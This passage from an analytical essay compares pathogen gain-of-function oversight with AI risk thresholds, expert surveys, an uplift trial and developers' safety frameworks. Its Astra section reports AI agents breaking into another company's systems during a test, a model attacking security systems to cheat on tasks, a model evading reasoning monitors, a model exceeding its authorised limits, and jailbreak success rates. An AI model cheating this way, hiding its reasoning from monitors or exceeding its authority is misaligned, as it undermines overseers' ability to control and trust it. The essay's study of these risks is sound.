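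Fouchier had suggested that a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that this would weaken the case for the research more than it would reduce the danger. If three out of four such viruses were harmless to people, the risk would fall by a factor of only four, but health officials who relied on the experiments would focus on the wrong strains three times out of four.

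### A review procedure instead of a threshold

The 2016 assessment did not lead to a threshold. A numerical limit would have done little to resolve the dispute while the estimates were so far apart. If the government had allowed each laboratory a 1 in a million chance per year of starting a pandemic, the risk from Fouchier's laboratory would have been about 30,000 times below the limit by his own estimate, while the risk from a typical laboratory would have been 100 to 1,000 times above it by Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

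The advisory board instead recommended lifting the pause once the government had a system for reviewing proposals. Many speakers at the board's January 2016 meeting had asked for more precision, including examples of experiments that should or should not go ahead, according to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The health department adopted a review framework and lifted the pause in December 2017. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes the framework's definition of a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be "highly transmissible", capable of uncontrollable spread, and highly virulent. Researchers who wanted federal money to enhance a pathogen to that level needed an extra review.

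This definition resembles a capability threshold for an AI model, because it describes what a pathogen can do and leaves out how likely it is to escape. The definition determined which experiments needed review, but not how low the risk had to be for reviewers to approve them.

The funding agencies decided which proposals to refer to the review panel. The panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025). Perhaps few proposals were dangerous, or perhaps the agencies referred too few. Outsiders could not easily tell which. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) urged the government to publish its reviews in advance and have senior officials sign off on approvals.

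The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute, and in May 2024 the White House issued a policy that required special reviews for more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described it as narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the final policy an A minus but complained that the public would learn little about the experiments under review. Scientists who feared for useful research were also largely optimistic about the policy.

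The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

### From review to prohibition

The replacement came more than ten months late. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that the government meanwhile suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics noted that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

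The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or the revival of an extinct one. A new independent body reviews the plans for borderline projects and advises the funding agency on whether they fall outside the ban. The policy applies to all biological agents, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

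The ban still has no numerical threshold. An experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it possible but highly unlikely. The second condition is less clear. If "could" covers any conceivable pandemic, the ban applies to a lot of ordinary microbiology, but if experts must think a pandemic reasonably likely, it may apply to almost nothing, since even Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance at no more than about 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

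The role of benefits in the policy is also uncertain. A footnote to the definition says reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against its possible harm to society. A researcher could therefore argue that a valuable experiment isn't "dangerous" as the policy defines it, and judging that argument would require the benefit estimates that nobody could make in 2016.

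The researcher still makes the first judgement and must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. The researcher's institution must check the statement, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which a researcher concludes that a project is not covered. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and long-standing critic of the experiments, approved of putting responsibility squarely on the investigators.

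The government gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the independent body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

### Stifled science and missing consent

Researchers object that vague rules also stop harmless work. A scientist who can lose five years of funding for misjudging a borderline experiment has good reason to avoid the whole area. 虎嗅网 reported that Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had praised parts of the 2024 policy, thought the new policy was intended to discourage all infectious disease research. In 2016, *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned that a long moratorium would leave important work undone or move it elsewhere.

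The complaint about definitions is strong, and some critics of the research share it. Lipsitch and Inglesby, for example, called "gain of function" too broad a term in 2014. However, a more precise definition, such as a list of named pathogens, can easily leave something out, even though it is clearer.

Critics of the research object that scientists have been judging their own work, and that other people bear most of the risk. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the postwar statement of research ethics. They read it as allowing experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits sufficiently offset the risks and no safer method could achieve the same benefits. Unlike the human subjects for whose protection the code was written, people who might catch an escaped virus can't refuse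 to take part, and most will never hear of the experiment.

Britain protected a nuclear plant's neighbours more strictly than its workers because the neighbours had not chosen the risk. A pandemic could likewise expose anyone to a risk they did not choose, including people in countries that had no say in the research. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) found no international rules for deciding whether such a project should go ahead. The American ban also applies only to federal funding. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

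## How experts estimate the risk from frontier AI

Frontier AI has no accident record comparable to the one virologists could draw on when they argued about laboratory leaks, because the catastrophes that worry regulators most, such as a pandemic started by an amateur with a chatbot's help, have not happened. Developers can test their models, though. In a typical evaluation, a model answers questions about virology or tries to break into a practice computer system, and testers score it. Ziosi and colleagues stress that such a score describes what a model can do and can't express risk by itself. Experts need to make several more estimates to get from the score to a risk.

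### From a test score to a risk

The risk that a chatbot helps an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, depends on whether the model contains enough knowledge to help (capability), whether the amateur can get that help from it (access), how many people try in a year (attempts), what share of them succeed (success) and how many people each success kills (harm). Multiplying attempts, success and harm gives the expected deaths per year. Capability and access affect this number by changing how many people try and what share succeed.

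Engineers who draw a fault tree for an airliner know from service records how often most parts fail. Experts who estimate AI risk lack such records for almost every step in the chain leading to harm. Even capability is hard to measure, because small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score. Testers may also give a model fewer tries or weaker tools than its later users will have, so a low score may understate what the model can do. Access to dangerous capabilities depends on the filters that refuse requests for them, and on how many users get around those filters.

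The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. The police may know of some people who tried to make a weapon, but they rarely know about those who gave up because it looked too difficult, and AI might change those people's minds. Past attempts are too few to show what share succeed. Estimates of harm also vary widely. Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs for a flu pandemic imply death tolls that differ by a factor of about 80.

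The links also affect one another. If a new model makes the work look easy, more people may try it, and more of them may succeed. An analyst who changes only the success rate would then understate the risk.

### What a panel of experts believes

When records are missing, researchers often ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

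For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something without a price, such as democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on with their existing practices, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophe for the five risks it rated most severe.

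| Risk | Existing practices (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

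The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under existing practices. They thought pragmatic efforts would reduce every risk but bring none below 5 percent. Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) would still be above 10 percent.

A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year, which is 20 times HSE's tentative ceiling for a disaster. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat that chance as intolerable. But the two figures describe different kinds of disaster. The experts were estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which could mean either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. If a life is worth $4 million, a million deaths equal a loss of $4 trillion, 40 times the financial threshold. The researchers had raised that threshold from $10 billion because some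 of the risks were already doing more damage than that each year. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe may have been thinking mostly of financial losses.

Combining the 18 risks into a single forecast would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent likely by 2030, but the overlap means they can't be treated as independent. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

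The narrow intervals in the table show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't allow for an error that most of the panel shares. Some panellists had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Earlier research on long-range forecasting found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

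The comparison between the scenarios is also imprecise, because the researchers deliberately described the pragmatic efforts in a single sentence and different experts may have imagined quite different policies. A regulator therefore can't use the fall from 21.5 to 12 percent to estimate what any particular rule would achieve.

Averages also hide how far individuals disagree. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of forecasts of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. If the 25th percentile were 0.03 percent, for example, the 75th would be about 3 percent, and half of the forecasts would fall outside that range. The estimates for Fouchier's laboratory were much further apart, but readers could trace that gap to particular assumptions about cabinets and quarantine. They can't do the same with a single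 probability of catastrophe, because it doesn't show which step leading to the catastrophe the forecasters disagree about.

### An experiment with novices

Nobody can check the panel's forecasts until 2030. But researchers have already been able to check one smaller forecast, about whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours a day and attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus was a harmless one.)

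About half of the participants could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A group of subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. They had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they had greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with or without it. This failed forecast is a reason to treat expert estimates of AI's effects with caution, though it doesn't discredit the Delphi panel, which answered different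 questions.

The result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, though. With only nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. Participants with AI were more likely to grow cells successfully (69 percent against 55 percent) and did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the chatbots often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

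To make use of the partial successes, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, a figure researchers call the uplift. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and an uplift below 1 would mean that AI lowers the chance of success.

### From uplift to a decision

A regulator could use this estimate to decide whether to allow a model. In an example with invented figures, five people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding without AI. That is an average of 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. The regulator will allow a model if it adds no more than 0.03 successes a year. This limit applies to marginal risk, the risk a product adds compared with a chosen baseline, which here is the internet without AI.

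| Uplift | Successes per year | Added by AI | Within the limit of 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | 0.037 | −0.013 | Yes |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 0.071 | 0.021 | Yes |
| 2.62 (high end) | 0.131 | 0.081 | No |

The model meets the limit if the uplift is below 1.6. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval well, there is about a one in three chance that the true uplift is higher. With the same evidence and limit, a regulator who goes by the central estimate would allow the model, while one who wants to be 95 percent sure would refuse it. A numerical limit is therefore incomplete until somebody decides how confident a developer must be of meeting it, which is another value judgment.

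The interval covers only uncertainty about the uplift. If there are ten attempts a year instead of five, the central estimate doubles to 0.042 and the model fails. A larger trial would narrow the range for uplift but would not improve the estimate of the number of attempts.

It is also doubtful that an uplift of 1.42 applies to real attempts. The trial gave participants a laboratory and most of the materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. Real attackers would normally face the safety filters that the trial left out. For these reasons, the trial may overstate the help an attacker would get. But an attacker can work for longer than eight weeks, practise at home and ask other people for advice. Some attackers also know more biology than the participants did, and may be better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Models have also improved since mid-2025, and Hong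 and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The 1.42 uplift is also for only one task. If an attempt needs three tasks in a row and AI helps equally and independently with each, the uplift for the whole attempt is 1.42³, or about 2.9. In the example, that would add 0.093 successes a year, three times the limit. The trial doesn't support such a large effect, since the uplift estimated with the same statistical model for completing all three central tasks was only 1.32. But a real project may involve many more steps, and nobody has measured how AI's help builds up over them.

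### Building a risk model

The regulator's example is a very simple risk model. Ziosi and colleagues describe several more elaborate ones from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the most expensive steps in a cyberattack and estimated how much AI reduces their cost. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted methods from nuclear and aerospace safety, working forwards from what an AI model can do and backwards from the harm. Murray and colleagues broke each scenario into a sequence of events, estimated how often each event would happen without AI, and then used AI models' test scores to help estimate how AI would change those figures. Researchers have used this last method to build nine risk models of cyberattacks.

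In one scenario, a criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. AI can collect email addresses, write the ransomware and compose convincing messages to employees. In an invented example, the group attacks 1,000 firms a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000, so victims lose $2 million a year. If AI lets the group attack twice as many firms and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the annual loss rises to $6 million.

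Cybercrime is a good place to start because there are many attacks to learn from, but errors in the estimates still multiply. If the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost per successful attack could each be half or double the estimate, the true total could be anywhere from $750,000 to $48 million. For a rare catastrophe with hardly any data, the analyst has to fill most gaps with expert opinion, so the result is not much better supported than the Delphi panel's.

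A model is still more useful than a single probability, because it shows what people disagree about. A company that thinks the estimate of $6 million is too high has to say which input is wrong, and somebody can then look for evidence about that input. Nuclear safety analyses have a similar advantage. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can give a false sense of precision, and that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a number.

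### What experts want from a threshold

The experts' doubts about measurement also appear in their views on thresholds. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 took part. Average scores could range from −2 (everybody strongly disagrees) to 2 (everybody strongly agrees).

The respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a developer has met a threshold (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the people who set thresholds (1.54). They firmly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so (−0.42). They were much less sure what a threshold should look like. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that it should be a number or a range of numbers, and on average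 they opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67).

Respondents from the private sector were less inclined than the others to say that the weaknesses of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46). They also slightly opposed deriving those thresholds from a judgment about unacceptable risk, which the others favoured (−0.08 against 0.70). About a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these differences are only suggestive. Schuett and colleagues also never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have implied that thresholds were.

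None of this shows what risk the public would accept. The researchers also ran an open consultation on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 45 people answered. Respondents had to hear about it, log in and write answers to questions about computing power and regulation, so they were hardly typical of the public. The researchers did not ask them how large a risk they would accept in exchange for AI's benefits.

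The experts seem to have given public opinion a small role. Of the ways to justify a threshold listed in the survey, using people's preferences appears to have had the least support, while cost-benefit analysis was one of the more popular. HSE criticised a similar attitude among experts in 1988. The Delphi panel rated users and the wider public as most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them.

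### Where the benefits go

Hardly any of this evidence includes benefits. The Delphi panel estimated harm, and Saeri and colleagues say that their ranking is not a cost-benefit analysis. The novice trial measured uplift, which can be good or bad, since a chatbot that teaches an attacker to grow cells also teaches a student who wants to cure a disease. But people usually count uplift only as a danger.

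The regulator's example can also show why benefits are hard to include. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each successful attack would kill 10,000 people and that the model would save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research. The model is well worth allowing on the central estimate of about 210 expected deaths a year, but not at the high end of the interval, where it adds 810. In practice, the estimate of lives saved would be just as uncertain as the estimate of deaths, which would make the net effect even harder to determine.

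The comparison also leaves out the option of releasing the model with a safeguard. Suppose a filter would halve the added risk but make the model 5 percent less useful to medical researchers. On the central estimate, the filter would prevent about 105 expected deaths, while the lost research would have saved 25 lives. The regulator should then require the filter, even though the model passes the test without it.

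Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers' policies make limited reference to weighing risks against benefits. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that have no price. These limitations are a good reason not to rely on its totals, but deciding whether to release a model still requires a judgment about the benefits, and leaving the benefits out of the calculation makes that judgment harder to see.

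### Are the probabilities worth using?

Some critics object to putting any probability on AI catastrophe. One participant in the OECD consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Critics have good reason to object, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and few known failure rates from which to calculate a probability, and good forecasters have built their records on other kinds of events. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as frequencies checked against real events.

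The usual reply to people who refuse to put a number on the risk is that anyone who decides whether to release a model has to assume a probability of catastrophe anyway. A regulator might think that a model would bring society $1 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If the regulator wants the benefits to exceed the expected harm, allowing the model makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent. Leaving that assumption unstated makes it harder for others to question.

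The reply seems right, but it doesn't make the estimates adequate. The regulator in this example only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1 percent. If every plausible estimate were below 0.01 percent, even very poor forecasts would be good enough. But if half the experts say 0.03 percent and half say 3 percent, the answer depends on which experts the regulator chooses, and averaging their estimates would hide this.

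Regulators can rely less on such estimates by choosing a rule that works tolerably well even if the estimates are wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo use a mathematical model in which a developer learns about a technology's dangers while building it, and the regulator can't see what the developer has learned. The developer wants to go further than the regulator would like, for instance because other people would bear much of the harm. In this model, the rule with the best worst-case result charges the developer a fixed fee and lets it experiment freely up to a hard limit.

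If a disaster would be rare but enormous, each year without one makes the developer slightly more confident, perhaps enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop. The limit guards against this. Under the rule, the regulator can raise the limit only in response to what it has learned for itself, so it doesn't have to trust the developer's estimates. The model still depends on probabilities, because it starts by assuming that the regulator and the developer agree on how likely the technology is to be safe.

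## The thresholds AI developers set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set limits on the risks from their own models. According to the UK government, each would publish a safety framework setting the threshold at which it would consider a severe risk "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If safeguards could not keep a risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

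Britain's HSE had also called its top band of risk "intolerable", but it attached a number to the word and the Seoul commitments did not. Koessler and colleagues report that a company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where people use the model. Companies were to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies had a deadline of early 2025 and wrote theirs first.

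### What the companies wrote

The leading developers chose capability thresholds. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that the relevant capability can be measured. This is practical, but a danger can be left without a threshold because nobody knows how to test for it.

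OpenAI has two levels for each danger. The table gives them for weapons and for cyberattacks.

| Danger | A model is High if it can | A model is Critical if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
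| Cyberattacks | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant security flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and stronger security against theft. A Critical model also needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. Until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, its policy is to "halt further development".

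Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) applies a threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set particular safety measures for each level of capability. Until February 2026, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate measures.

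The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that could help people with low to medium resources do severe additional harm with such weapons. Before general release of a model that crosses this threshold, the company must make a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

All three companies therefore use words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "acceptable" where an aviation regulator would use a probability. OpenAI comes closest to a risk threshold because it states how severe a harm has to be, but it doesn't state how likely that harm may be. Two companies could both say they had "sufficiently" minimised the risk even if one had cut the yearly chance of thousands of deaths to 1 in 1,000 and the other had cut it to 1 in a million.

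### Deriving one threshold from the other

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap. They argued that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because people care about deaths and damage, and a model's capabilities matter only because they can lead to such harm. A risk threshold also puts different dangers on one scale. Without one, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks represents as much danger as its Critical level for biological weapons, or whether the company is spending its safety budget in the right place. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, while testers can measure capabilities fairly well. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

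Suppose, to take an invented example, that a company decides its AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. In the company's risk model, ten amateurs a year attempt such an attack, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is already 1 in 10,000. The AI model may therefore at most double an amateur's chance of success. That doubling is the capability threshold, and testers can look for it in trials with novices.

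The same calculation shows how effective safeguards must be. If filters stop nine out of ten amateurs from getting any help, the AI model could multiply the remaining amateurs' chance of success by 11 before the added risk reached the limit. Without filters, and with 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the model could raise each amateur's chance by only 10 percent before reaching the limit. A capability threshold therefore depends on the number of attackers, and intelligence agencies know more about that than any AI company. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know the models while governments know the threats.

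Because the inputs are so uncertain, they wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might, for example, have to notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds the limit. They also thought companies should start work on thresholds at once, but that regulators had the most legitimacy to define them, because doing so means deciding how much a life is worth and how much caution uncertainty deserves. Companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

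The acceptable level of risk should also depend on the benefits, but Koessler and colleagues found few industries with a systematic method for including them. Shipping regulators, who have such a method, used aviation, which has good statistics and a good safety record, to work out how much benefit society should get for each expected death. They measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

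Companies adopted only the second half of the recommendation. They rely on capability thresholds but have not published the risk thresholds that those are supposed to be based on. The measurement argument has held up better, as OpenAI's experience with a model called Astra shows.

### Astra reaches the top level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

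OpenAI was already dealing with an accident that did not involve Astra. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a test of hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It gave both the accident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

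By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

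This supports the view that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. OpenAI went from doubt to a firm conclusion in 25 days, but its announcement contains no estimate of how likely anyone is to do serious damage with Astra. The conclusion still took judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems and the published expert tests describe one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that two is not many, but to its credit it chose the more cautious reading.

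### What the Critical level triggered

Two days later OpenAI released the model. In the announcement that called Astra Critical, the company also said it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released model would do defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and other trusted users were to follow.

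OpenAI's restrictions are a rough way of weighing benefits against harm, though its written test for release covers only whether the safeguards are good enough. The skill that helps a defender find and fix a security flaw also helps a thief exploit it. By giving the riskiest abilities to selected defenders first, the company tried to keep much of the benefit while withholding the means of attack from everyone else. It admitted that the safeguards would also interrupt legitimate work.

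It is hard for outsiders to judge whether those safeguards are sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, somebody who tried 20 would have a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including separate software that screens requests and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how much risk remains.

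The other danger is that the model does damage without anyone asking it to. OpenAI tested both models for this by giving them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The company also monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which is estimated to use about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

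Monitoring a model's written reasoning works less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

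The threshold led to stronger safeguards and some delay but did not stop the release, and OpenAI had never said that it would. Its Critical level works like the catastrophic class in aviation, where a manufacturer may still build the aircraft if it meets a stricter standard. But the FAA wrote the aviation standard, put a number on it and has to agree that the design complies. OpenAI wrote its own threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided what counted as sufficient, and it stood to earn money from the model. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide and a committee of the board oversees them.

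The instruction to halt development did not stop all training of Astra, because it applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company specified new safeguards and paused only the work that did not meet them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after it first suspected that Astra had reached that level, it was still promising a revision, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the announcement of the 2025 version.

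Reuters reported at the end of September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

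Astra crossed the highest capability threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI still put it on sale. It held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. In both cases OpenAI based its decision on a judgement about safeguards. Holding back a finished model is expensive, which is evidence that OpenAI takes that judgement seriously. But it has not published the standard a model must meet, so outsiders can't predict when GPT-6.1 Astra will be good enough or check afterwards that it was.

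### Promises that depend on rivals

AI developers can change the thresholds they set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

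The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company may not make anybody safer. If less careful rivals carry on, one of them builds the dangerous model anyway, and the company that paused has less money and less influence over what happens next. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI has similarly complained that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

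The problem is real, but the new condition removes the promise to stop when people would most want it. If several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that even after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. A voluntary delay reduces risk as much as a promised one of the same length, but nobody else can plan on it.

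OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

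These conditions are stricter than they might have been, and the requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival should prevent two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening theirs in response to each other. But the least careful company still sets the minimum for everyone else, and OpenAI decides what increase in risk is meaningful.

### The moving baseline

Such clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, which is appealing. If people can already get instructions for making a weapon from another company's free model, withholding a second model that can produce the same instructions deprives people of its benefits without stopping any attackers.

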